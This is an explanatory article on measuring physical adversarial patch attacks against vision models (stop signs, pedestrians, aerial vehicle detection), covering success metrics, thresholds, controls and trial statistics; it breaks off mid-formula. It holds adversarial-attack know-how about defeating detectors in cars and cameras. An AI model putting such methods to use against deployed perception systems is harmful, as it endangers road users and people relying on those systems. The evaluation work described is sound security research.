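# Measuring physical adversarial attacks: how tests are run and why digital results fail to predict them

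## What a physical attack test measures

A physical adversarial attack is a printed or built object that causes a computer vision system to misinterpret the scene in front of its camera. Researchers have put such patterns on stop signs, posters, shirts and the roofs of cars. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies these as evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the input it receives in use. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Much evasion research uses image files. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixels after the image is captured, from physical attacks, which change the object or something in front of the lens beforehand. Research on physical attacks dates from 2016, when Alexey Kurakin and colleagues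 photographed printed adversarial images with a phone and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them.

Printing, weather, the camera lens and software can all change an attack between the attacker's file and the model's input, and the model may itself be only one part of a larger system, such as a car. The meaning of a reported success rate depends on how much of this the test included.

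### Models, patches and goals

An image classifier takes a whole picture and returns one label, with a score for each class it knows. An object detector locates and labels individual objects by returning a list of rectangles, called boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Software then discards every box that scores below a set threshold. A stop sign with a score of 0.4 therefore counts as detected at a threshold of 0.3 and missed at 0.5.

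Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, as *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains. A detector scores hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap the same object, then keeps the best one and deletes its neighbours. If a pattern suppresses only the best box, the next-best one takes its place. To hide the object, the pattern has to push the scores of all the overlapping boxes below the detection threshold at once.

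Physical attacks usually use an adversarial patch, a bounded pattern optimised by computer to make a vision model err when the pattern appears in the scene. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two uses of patches against detectors. A hiding attack stops the detector from reporting an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not. Attacks can also be targeted, meaning they must produce one chosen wrong answer, or untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts.

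The choice of success criterion alone can change a test's main result, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of trials in which the attack met that criterion. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it "rifle", and a baseball with one meant to produce the label "espresso". They took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, "turtle" in 2 and something else in 16. The ASR is therefore 82% as a targeted attack, which requires the chosen label, and 98% as an untargeted attack, which requires only a wrong label. For the baseball, the figures are 59% and 90%. The classifier labelled unpatterned prints of both objects correctly every time.

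The same work introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), now standard in physical attacks. EOT optimises a pattern's average effect over many simulated changes of angle, distance, light and camera noise, rather than its effect in one picture. The pattern then has a reasonable chance of working under real changes that resemble the simulated ones.

Tests also differ in which model the attacker had. In a white-box test, the attack was made using the tested model itself, which gives something close to a worst case. In a black-box transfer test, it was made on another model and carried over, which is closer to the situation of someone attacking a commercial product. This difference can greatly affect the result, as Wu and colleagues' digital tests show. They scored detectors by average precision, a summary of accuracy over all thresholds that runs from 0 to 100. A patch made on one version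 of the detector Faster R-CNN cut that detector's score for people from 78.7 to 24.5. On a different detector, YOLOv3, the same patch cut the score from 81.6 to 57.6. A plain grey rectangle, which involved no optimisation, cut it to 65.6, a drop two thirds as large. The rectangle served as a control, which is a clean scene or an ordinary object of the same size, tested in the same way to show what happens without the attack.

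### From pixels to braking

A patch meant to hide a stop sign from an approaching car starts as a digital file and becomes a physical object, which a camera then turns back into a digital file. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this process "virtual-real-virtual" in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Each conversion loses part of the pattern.

An adversarial pattern begins as optimised pixels. In a digital evaluation it stays in that form, and software inserts it into pictures of stop signs and passes them to the model. The pattern has not yet degraded, and Wu and colleagues suspected that artefacts along the edge of a pasted patch even help the attack.

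Printing a patch changes it, because printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can, and paper and resolution limit the fine detail. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) used an industrial printer worth about $35,000 and still found that 99.34% of pixels differed between digitally pasted and printed versions of a patch. That figure overstates the effect of printing because it counts even the slightest change. Photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart differed in 78% of their pixels.

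The print has to be attached to a real object. A roadside sign is seldom square to the camera, and any real surface has edges. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, point out that a digital patch larger than the vehicle's flat panel needs a surface that the vehicle does not have. Lighting also affects the result. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed a printed roof patch on a parked car from about 60 metres up. In one series of frames, the patch reduced the car's detection score to 51% of its usual value in sunlight and 21% in shade.

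The lens and sensor then reduce the pattern to the number of pixels it covers in the image. In Shrestha and colleagues' aerial set-up, a pattern 256 elements wide spans two metres, and each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The pattern is therefore about 36 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel averages about seven elements along that width. Image signal processing (ISP), which turns the camera's raw sensor readings into a picture, alters what is left.

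Wu and colleagues tried to find out why patches perform worse in physical tests than in digital ones. They used printed photographs of people, which they called paper dolls, with small printed patches laid on top. These avoid the difficulties of large posters and cloth, yet the patches did only slightly better on them than on full-size posters. They concluded that the imaging process accounts for most of the drop in performance. This is a reasonable inference for their detector and prints, though it rests on 20 photographs.

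The model then receives its input, and most physical evaluations end by scoring its output on each frame. An error on a frame counts as a model-level success for the attack. In a car, however, a tracker links detections from one frame to the next and bridges short gaps, and some cars hold a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that, against such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when a detection could occur, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If each attack succeeds on 50% of frames, the hiding attack can therefore fail completely while the appearing attack succeeds completely.

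The last link is system-level success, which is an error in what the whole product shows or does, such as driving over the stop line. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed full-size printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often each detector reported the sign in each distance band, and made a driving simulator drop detections to match. The strongest attack had a model-level ASR of 71.2%, but no attack made the simulated car cross the line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One of the patched signs was still detected in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake.

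Kinds of test differ mainly in how much of this chain they include.

| Kind of test | Print and mounting | Light, lens, sensor and ISP | Model | Tracking and memory | Vehicle action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital evaluation | No | Simulated at most | Yes | No | No |
| Printed patch filmed indoors | Print yes, mounting rarely | Yes, under easy conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Outdoor footage scored afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
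| Outdoor detection rates fed to a simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simulated | Simulated |
| Complete vehicle driven past the sign | Yes | Yes | Yes, but closed to inspection | Yes | Yes, if the product acts on signs |

The labels "physical" and "real-world" apply to every row except the top one. For its real-world test, for instance, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) pinned printed signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. This is a legitimate test of printing and imaging, but it reproduces few of the conditions found on roads.

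### The digital-to-physical gap

If D is an attack's digital ASR and P is its physical ASR under otherwise matched conditions, the digital-to-physical gap is D − P, in percentage points. The ratio P/D is the share of the digital effect that remains in the physical test. An attack that scores 80% on pasted images and 40% on photographs of the printed patch has a gap of 40 points and a ratio of 0.5. An attack that falls from 10% to 5% has the same ratio but a gap of 5 points, so it helps to report both.

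Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the digital score of 80% came from the detector used to make the patch. The patch covered a third of the sign, the camera faced the sign head-on, and a single frame without a detection counted as a success. The physical score of 40% came from a newer detector, a patch half the size and a camera 30 degrees to the side, and the detector had to miss the sign during the entire approach. The difference is still 40 points, but five things changed between the tests, and printing is only one of them. To isolate the effect of printing, the tester would have to paste the smaller patch into pictures from the same camera position, run the newer detector and apply the stricter rule. The original scores are consistent with a result of 40% on that digital test, which would mean printing made no difference, or 25%, which would mean the printed patch worked better than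 the digital one.

Biton and colleagues come close to a matched comparison of digital and printed patches. They kept the patches, the detector, the camera and the half-metre distance the same, and measured the detector's confidence in five objects. For YOLOv3, mean confidence was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with the patch pasted in digitally and 0.88 with it printed. The pasted patches lowered confidence by 0.41 and the printed ones by 0.08, about a fifth as much. Five objects is a small sample, and a drop in confidence doesn't necessarily mean the detector missed the object, but the printed patches' weaker effect can be attributed to printing and recapture.

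Woo and Lee's study measures digital and physical results differently. The digital score compares each image with and without the patch and averages the percentage drops in confidence. The physical score divides the average confidence over all frames with the patch by the average over a different set of frames without it, because nobody can film the same outdoor scene twice. The roof patch cut confidence by 72.6% digitally, and in its best sunlit result on the side street, average confidence was a quarter of its level without the patch. Because the two scores are calculated differently, the similarity between these results is not evidence that the patch worked as well once printed.

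It is safer to compare how the designs rank within each measure. Strips laid around the car beat the roof patch in the digital test, 85.5% to 72.6%, so a designer relying on that test would have printed the strips. But the roof patch worked better on the side street, with a parked car in sunlight. It left 25% and 29% of the score in the two series of frames, while the strips left 43% and 75%.

Physical attacks usually succeed less often than digital ones, but sometimes they succeed more often. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) found both results in a single experiment. They photographed printed patches on seven objects, estimated the camera position for each photograph, and pasted the same patches into computer renderings from the same positions. Closer than a metre and nearly head-on, the pasted patches succeeded 50% of the time and the printed ones 63%. At the same distance but more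 than 45 degrees off to the side, the pasted patches succeeded 60% of the time and the printed ones 0.2%. Over all positions, the rates were 52% and 45%, a modest gap that hides how much the size and direction of the difference varied with camera position.

Yuan and Zhang attribute the large difference to pasting the patch, which keeps it looking as it does from the front even where a real patch would be seen from the side. Some of the rest may come from using renderings instead of photographs. Yuan and Zhang recommend reporting an operational envelope, the set of distances, angles and other conditions under which one fixed attack works, instead of a single average.

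### When a test could not have shown success

A physical ASR near zero can mean either that the attack does not work or that the test could not detect it working. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their trial of printed decals, which found no sign that the attack transferred to the physical world. The upper confidence bound on the transferred rate was 13.3%, and the rate in simulation was only 12.1%, so the result is consistent with the decals working as well in print as in simulation. This happens easily with small samples. An attack that works 12% of the time has more than a one in four chance of producing no successes in ten independent trials.

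More trials do not help if the model fails without the attack. The useful measure is attack gain, the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it. If the clean object already goes undetected, the gain can only be zero or negative. In the stop-sign measurements behind Wang and colleagues' simulator study, one detector, YOLOv2, never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres. The 71.2% quoted above for the strongest attack is the average miss rate over nine distance bands, five of which lie beyond 20 metres. The same average for the clean sign is 66.4%, so the attack gain is about 5 points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. Nearly all of the attack's effect occurred within 10 metres of the sign, and most of it within 5.

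The same error can occur when testing a whole product. Two of the four production cars in the commercial test by Wang and colleagues do not display stop signs at all, so a hiding attack tested on either car without a clean sign for comparison would have scored 100%.

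## Deciding what counts as success

A success rate depends on what counts as a successful attack in a trial and which trials are included in the total. Published tests differ on both, so two attacks that work equally well can have very different success rates.

### Classifiers

A classifier returns one label per photograph, which keeps the basic formulas short:

untargeted ASR = photographs with any wrong label ÷ all photographs of the attacked object

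targeted ASR = photographs with the attacker's chosen label ÷ all photographs of the attacked object

Many classifiers also rank their guesses, so a tester can set a harder criterion by requiring the true label to be missing from the top five guesses (top-5) rather than just from first place (top-1). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used both criteria in the phone-camera experiment that began research on physical attacks. With their simplest method, which shifts every pixel once by a small amount, the classifier got 64% of the photographs wrong under top-1 and 32% under top-5.

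The rate also depends on how much the attacker may change. In digital attacks, a success usually counts only if the alteration stays within a fixed limit. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack can do well at one limit and poorly at another. With a patch, the attacker may change the pixels by any amount, and the limit is on the patch's size. A patch's ASR therefore means little without the share of the object that the patch covers.

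Kurakin and his co-authors also wanted to know how many digital successes survive printing and photography. They defined a destruction rate:

destruction rate = images classified correctly when clean, wrongly when attacked, and correctly again in the photograph ÷ images classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked

One of the more elaborate methods pushes an image, over many small steps, towards the label that the classifier rates least likely. The classifier mislabelled 99% of the digital files made this way, but photographing them undid 72% of those successes. The simple method fooled the classifier on only 64% of the files, but lost just 12.5% of its successes when the images were photographed. On photographs, the simple method was the stronger attack, fooling the classifier 64% of the time compared with 40% for the elaborate method.

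The destruction rate counts adversarial images that stop fooling the classifier when photographed, but not images that start fooling it. For the simple method, one success in eight disappeared in the photographs. The digital-to-physical gap was still close to zero, because the classifier's accuracy was 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photographs. About as many other images must have gone from correctly classified to misclassified. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the destruction rate to compare camera distances, but the measure is now mainly of historical interest.

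### Two thresholds for detectors

A detector returns boxes, and the tester has to decide which of them count as finding the object. The confidence threshold settles how high a box must score. For position, testers use intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the predicted box and the true box share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

IoU is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not touch, and the customary threshold is 0.5. Suppose a detector draws its box around a person's head and chest, covering the top 45% of the true box and nothing else. The IoU is 0.45. A tester with a threshold of 0.5 records a miss, and a tester with a threshold of 0.3 records a detection. The usual rate for a hiding attack is then:

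hiding ASR = attacked objects without a box that passes both thresholds ÷ all attacked objects

Raising either threshold means fewer boxes count as detections, which makes a hiding attack look stronger. A higher confidence threshold makes an appearing attack look weaker, because fewer phantom boxes pass it.

Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, argue that an IoU threshold of 0.5 overstates success. They scored several attacks on computer-generated pictures of people at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.5. Against the detector Fast R-CNN, the ASR of AdvTexture, an earlier adversarial fabric pattern, fell from 17.9% at 0.5 to 1.5% at 0.01, where almost any overlapping box counts as a detection. The ASR of AdvYolo, an earlier patch, fell only from 16.4% to about 15%, so which of the two attacks ranks higher depends on the threshold.

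Rankings of models can reverse in the same way. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, pasted patches onto pictures of people and tested both detectors and vision-language models, which answer written requests about a picture in text, here by giving the coordinates of a box. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Qwen3-VL-2B failed less often than PaliGemma 2-3B (20.1% against 55.2%), but at 0.9 it failed more often (95.6% against 68.6%). Qwen3-VL-2B returned a box every time, whereas most of PaliGemma 2-3B's failures were pictures for which it returned no box, and those count as failures at any threshold.

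How much the confidence threshold affects the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the detector. When Li and colleagues filmed people in printed clothing, the ASR against Fast R-CNN was 82% at a threshold of 0.5 and changed little at other thresholds. The ASR against YOLOv8 and two other detectors varied noticeably more with the threshold.

### One clip, several results

In an invented example, a camera films a patched object for ten frames, and the detector reports confidences of 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.44, 0.41, 0.35, 0.28, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.61. Without the patch, the confidence is 0.90 in every frame. All the bounding boxes are in the right place.

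| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Frames without a detection, threshold 0.5 | 50% |
| Frames without a detection, threshold 0.3 | 10% |
| Mean confidence drop | 46% |
| Hidden for five frames in a row, threshold 0.5 | Yes |
| Never detected, threshold 0.5 | No |

A tester could report 100% attack success with a threshold of 0.65 and zero with a threshold of 0.25. The clean object easily passes both, so comparing against it would not reveal a problem with either threshold.

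The mean confidence drop needs no threshold. The ten scores average 0.484, which is 46% below 0.90. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, prefer a similar measure because they think the frame-by-frame ASR used in earlier work does not allow a fair comparison between patches. They take the highest detection score in each frame and average it over the frames. This works well for ranking patches under identical conditions, but an average does not show whether the detector ever lost the object. Ten frames at exactly 0.484 would also give 46%, but the detector would miss the object in every frame at a threshold of 0.5 and detect it in every frame at 0.3.

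Some detectors also give each box an objectness score, which rates how likely the box is to contain any object. Woo and Lee based two measures on this score, the average objectness reduction rate for digital tests and the objectness score ratio for physical ones. Averaging the drops image by image can give a different result from comparing overall averages. If one image's score falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and another's stays at 0.30, the average reduction is 25%, but the ratio of the average scores is 62.5%, a drop of 37.5%. Woo and Lee also reported detection accuracy in their digital tests, to check whether lower objectness led to worse detection.

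Counting consecutive missed frames better reflects how an attack would affect a moving vehicle. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, filmed from a car driving at about 7 km/h towards a person with a printed patch on the chest. The longest unbroken stretch in which the person went completely undetected was 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, for their own patch and between 5 and 12 frames for three earlier ones. Such figures should be reported with the car's speed and the frame rate, because the 69-frame stretch began when the car was less than 4 metres away, and a car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, or about nine frames of the same video.

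### Which trials belong in the total

Suppose the ten-frame clip had started further from the object, with ten earlier frames in which the detector found neither the patched object nor the clean one. At a threshold of 0.5, the patched object would be missing from 15 of the 20 frames, so the ASR over all frames would be 75%. Over only the frames in which the detector found the clean object, the ASR would still be 50%. The attack gain over all frames would be 25 points. All three figures are correct, but only the 75% includes failures that the patch did not cause.

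In a digital test, the tester can run the detector on each picture before pasting in the patch and drop any picture in which it misses the object. A physical test has to approximate this, for instance by keeping only distances at which the detector reliably finds the unpatched object.

Liang and colleagues use a stricter measure, conditional ASR, which counts only pictures in which the model still locates the person when a plain grey square covers the same area as the patch. They prefer this to subtracting the grey square's failure rate, because subtraction can make a strong attack look weak. If the grey square alone defeats the model on 60% of pictures, a patch that defeats it on all the others scores at most 40 points by subtraction but 100% by the conditional rate.

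A filtered rate describes only the pictures that passed the filter. On street scenes, InternVL3-2B, one of the models tested, located the person behind the grey square in 305 of 999 pictures. Its conditional ASR of 35.4% therefore covers less than a third of the set, presumably the easier pictures. A reader needs to know how many pictures passed the filter as well as the rate.

Choosing test images because the attack has already succeeded on them digitally is riskier. Kurakin et al. repeated their experiment using only images that the classifier got right when clean and confidently wrong when attacked digitally. This raised the share of mislabelled photographs from 64% to 95% for the simple method, but lowered it from 40% to 12.5% for the least-likely-label method. They suggest that the elaborate methods reach high confidence through fine pixel adjustments that are lost when the image is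 photographed.

Some papers treat the detector's output on the clean picture as the ground truth. Bagley and colleagues, and Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, score digital attacks this way, so the clean score is 100% by definition. This leaves out people whom the detector would have missed anyway. It also counts the detector's false detections as correct, so if the detector marked a person in an empty doorway, a patch gets credit for removing that box.

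### Mean average precision

The most common measure in digital tests is the drop in mean average precision (mAP). It combines two quantities:

precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes that the detector reports

recall = correct boxes ÷ all real objects

A box is correct if its class is right and its IoU passes a threshold. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence, works down the list and plots precision against recall. Average precision is the area under that curve for one class, and mAP is its mean over all classes. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages the result over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises loosely fitting boxes more than a single threshold of 0.5 does.

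Precision is calculated over every box the detector reports, so mAP can fall even when the detector still finds every real object. Suppose a detector finds the one person in each of ten pictures, each time with a confidence of 0.8. Its average precision is 100%. A patch then makes it report ten more people in the background, with a confidence of 0.9, without changing the original detections. The false boxes rank first, so precision never rises above 50%. The common calculation uses, for each level of recall, the highest precision at that level or any higher one, so average precision falls to 50% even though all ten people are still detected. If the false boxes had scored 0.7, they would have ranked last and average precision would have stayed at 100%.

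Such boxes occur in practice. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator and found that their attack produced false detections as well as misplaced boxes. They treat the larger loss of mAP as evidence of a stronger attack. That is reasonable for an attack meant to confuse a detector, but the loss does not show that the detector missed the trucks.

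False boxes can also come from the attacked person. Cao and colleagues show cases in which a patch breaks one good box into several poor ones, or shrinks it to the upper body. None of the new boxes reaches an IoU of 0.5, so both mAP and the usual ASR record a miss. They argue that a car would still brake, and they propose a practical attack success rate (PASR):

PASR = images in which at least one person has no box touching them ÷ images in which the detector found a person before patching

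The choice of measure can change which attack ranks higher. In digital tests on YOLOv3, T-SEA was the stronger patch by mAP, cutting it to 32%, compared with 56% for DePatch. By PASR, DePatch was slightly ahead, at 40% to 36%. PASR is strict about boxes but lenient about images, since it counts an image as a success if the detector misses just one person in a crowd. A patch of random noise scored 17% by PASR and 12% by ordinary ASR on the same detector.

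Liang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of misplaced boxes. They consider a missing box the safer failure, because the rest of the system can detect that no box was returned, whereas a high-confidence box in the wrong place looks like a correct detection. They are most concerned about a box that fits the patch instead of the person. If the person's box is twice as tall as it is wide and a square patch is half as wide as that box, a box around the patch has an IoU of 0.125 with the person's box. PASR counts this as a failed attack, but the box is only a quarter of the person's height, so software that estimates distance from box height would place the person four times too far away. Which view is right depends on whether the product acts on the presence of a box or on its size.

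### Criteria in recent papers

The table shows how eight recent papers score their attacks. Where a paper uses several measures, it lists the one most relevant here.

| Paper | Success, or score | Thresholds | Divided by, or compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | A person in the image has no box touching them (digital) | Any overlap counts as a detection | Images with a person detected before patching |
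| Li and colleagues | Person not detected in the frame (physical) | Confidence 0.5, IoU 0.5 | All frames |
| Bagley and colleagues | Mean of each frame's highest score (physical) | None | Blank and random patches in the same set-up |
| Woo and Lee | Mean objectness with the patch (physical) | None | Mean objectness in separate clean frames |
| *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* | Average precision for people (digital) | IoU 0.5 to 0.95, averaged | All labelled people, about half of them patched |
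| Zhu and colleagues | Drop in mAP over all classes (digital) | IoU 0.45 | Clean images |
| Yan and colleagues | "Attack success", not defined (physical) | Not stated | 20 trials at each distance and angle |
| Liang and colleagues | No box in the right place (digital) | IoU 0.5; confidence 0.5 or 0.3 for detectors, none for vision-language models | Images still located behind a grey square |

No two rows use the same combination. On the half-patched set in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches*, an attack that hid every patched person and did nothing else would still leave about half of the average precision.

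Digital and physical results within one paper often use different measures too. Cao and colleagues list nine earlier attacks, eight of which report mAP, and note that the few papers that report an ASR use it only for physical tests. Yan and colleagues also use ASR only for physical tests. Readers cannot subtract an ASR from a drop in mAP, so they cannot calculate the gap between digital and physical results from these papers. Zhu and colleagues report "high attack success rates" in the physical world without giving a number.

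### Choosing a metric from the harm

The tester should base the metric on the harm at issue by working out what error the deployed system would have to make, and for how long, before that harm occurs. An attack succeeds if it causes that error for that long at the thresholds the system really uses. Each trial is one complete encounter, and the total includes only conditions in which the system works without the attack. The tester should fix all of these criteria before filming, since the ten-frame clip shows how much freedom there is to choose them afterwards.

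An attack on emergency braking succeeds when a gap in detection extends beyond the last point at which the car can stop, so the tester has to record where the gap occurs as well as its length. A badly fitting box counts as a detection failure if the car judges distance from the box's height, but not if the car brakes for any box labelled as a person. An appearing attack succeeds only if the phantom object lasts long enough for the product to act on it.

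The same reasoning applies to systems that return a number. *SwitchPatch* (2025) counts an attack on distance estimation as successful when the error reaches 14%, or 1.4 metres for an object 10 metres away. An error of that size may matter a great deal when parking but very little when following another car at a wide gap. Mean confidence and mAP are useful for comparing patch designs or describing general damage to a detector, but neither corresponds to a harmful event.

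If a security camera raises an alarm at any detection, an attack succeeds only when a person crosses the whole view without being detected once. If the ten frames above recorded one crossing, and the camera's threshold were 0.5, they would count as one failed trial.

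## Choosing controls and the number of trials

After defining success, a tester has to decide what to compare the attack with and how many times to repeat it. Both decisions mattered in the September 2026 decal study by Shrestha and colleagues. In simulation, an ordinary marking of the same size reproduced much of the decal's apparent success against detectors, and the printed trial mentioned earlier was too small to be conclusive.

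### What each control measures

Testing the object without a patch measures how often the detector fails anyway. Any patch covers part of the object, so this test alone cannot separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering. A blank patch of the same size, usually grey, white or black, measures the effect of covering. A random-noise patch adds the effect of a busy texture. An unoptimised patch, such as the picture or marking the attacker started from, measures the effect of that image without the adversarial changes. In a physical test, the control also needs the same material and mounting as the attack, because glare from glossy paper can hide part of an object regardless of what is printed on the paper.

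An attack gain means little unless the tester says which control's failure rate they subtracted. In digital tests by Woo and Lee, a random patch on the car roof cut the detector's mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the optimised patch cut it to 6.0%, so the random patch alone produced 72% of the optimised patch's drop. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. Their objectness scores support this, falling by an average of 29% with the random patch and 73% with the optimised one, but their mAP figures for the roof patch do not.

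The choice of control can also change how effective an attack appears. Zhu and colleagues pasted several control patches onto pictures from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. The mean average precision (mAP) of the detector Faster R-CNN was 41.2% with a random noise patch, 35.9% with a grey one and 32.6% with a white one. NPAP, an earlier optimised attack, reduced it to 29.1%, which is 12.1 points lower than with the noise patch but only 3.5 points lower than with the white one.

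A white or black patch is not always the stronger control, however. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, compares optimised patches with black patches, noise patches and pictures of an unrelated sign. Black and noise patches in the background of a scene had no effect at any size. As patches got smaller, noise and the unrelated sign almost always had an ASR below 10%, while black patches still exceeded 10% in some attacks. Testers cannot be sure beforehand which control will affect a detector most, so it is safer to run several and report the optimised patch's gain over the strongest.

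Shrestha and colleagues placed a two-metre decal on simulated vehicles seen from the air. Their control was the unoptimised cargo marking from which they had developed the decal, and they counted only views in which the detector found the vehicle when it carried neither the decal nor the marking. Across two versions of the decal and four detectors, the raw ASR ranged from 2.9% to 6.8% for the decals and from 1.1% to 4.9% for the controls. The table shows the version they later printed.

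| Detector | ASR with decal | ASR with control | Attack gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 (from unrounded rates) |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |

The control accounts for 38% of the raw rate on Faster R-CNN and 92% on FCOS, so much of the apparent success came from covering part of the vehicle.

The choice of control mattered more for SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The decal's ASR was 12.7%, the cargo marking's was 0.1% and a plain grey square's was 8.2%. The attack gain is therefore 12.6 points over the marking but only 4.5 over the square. The marking's ASR may be so low because the marking helps the model recognise a truck. Adding it to the box truck in the test made the predicted vehicle area more accurate in 98% of views.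 The gain over the marking measures what optimisation added to the design, and the gain over the square measures the attacker's advantage over taping a plain sheet to the roof.

Physical controls take extra time because someone has to mount and film each one. Bagley and colleagues reduced the work by placing a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, so they could switch between attacks, a black screen and random noise without moving anything. The detector's scores tended to fall with distance even when the screen showed only noise. A tester with only one control, filmed up close, could have mistaken this decline for an effect of the attack.

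With printed patches, the tester can swap the attack and the control at each position. Krishnamachari's guide for engineering and computing students, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), recommends running both under the same conditions and in random order. If the tester ran all the controls in the morning and all the attacks in the afternoon, a change in the light could look like an effect of the patch.

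### What a run of failures can show

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed a vehicle with and without the decal, photographed seconds apart from the same position. A small model photographed from proportionally closer appears the same size as a real vehicle seen from the air, so they could convert each camera distance into an equivalent altitude. In 21 pairs this altitude fell within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. The detector found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

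If the attack's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21, this gives 0.133, the 13.3% bound quoted earlier. An attack with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of sets of 21 trials. A decal that worked 12.1% of the time, the simulated rate for views from nearly overhead, would fail all 21 trials in about 7% of sets, so the result cannot exclude that rate at the usual 5% standard.

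The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera poses. Shrestha and colleagues treat the pose as the independent unit when they analyse confidence scores, but their 13.3% bound counts every pair separately. If repeated pairs from one pose always gave the same result, n would be 7 and the same formula would give a bound of 34.8%, a figure not in their paper. The right bound is probably between the two.

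A similar formula applies when every trial succeeds. The chance that all n trials succeed is p^n, so the lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/n). Some vehicle tests use three runs, and three successes in three runs show only that the rate is at least 36.8%. In the table below, the 13.3% comes from Shrestha and colleagues, and the other figures are further calculations with these two formulas.

| Independent trials | Highest plausible rate if all fail | Lowest plausible rate if all succeed |
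|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 7 | 34.8% | 65.2% |
| 21 | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

To show that an attack works less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent trials in which it always fails. If the attack succeeds once, the tester needs 93 trials. Krishnamachari also notes that failing to find a difference is not evidence that two things are equal, and advises researchers to state in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible. In a patch test, this means choosing the limit, such as 5%, before filming.

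Attack gain needs more trials than a single rate, because both of the rates in the subtraction are uncertain. Suppose the detector misses the object in 12 of 20 trials with the attack and 6 of 20 with the control. The gain is 30 points, but its approximate 95% interval runs from 1 to 59. Pairing each attack trial with a control trial under the same conditions usually narrows the interval. Krishnamachari gives a rule of thumb for paired tests, which provides an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

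number of pairs ≈ 8 ÷ (Δ/s)²

Here Δ is the smallest gain worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If the attack causes a miss in one in five pairs and never prevents one, Δ is 20 points, s is 40 points, and the test needs about 32 pairs.

All these calculations assume that the model works on the clean object. Shrestha and colleagues also wanted to test segmentation, but the model outlined the clean vehicle well enough in only 5 of 24 photographs. They reported the physical success rate for segmentation as undefined rather than zero, and advised future testers to check clean frames before the session begins.

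### Why video frames are not independent trials

A ten-second approach filmed at 30 frames per second yields 300 frames. They all show the same print on the same object in the same weather, and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if the detector misses the object in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Krishnamachari gives the example of a million data packets from a single simulated network run, which amount to one trial observed a million times. Counting such observations as separate trials is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

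A standard formula estimates how many independent trials the frames are worth:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

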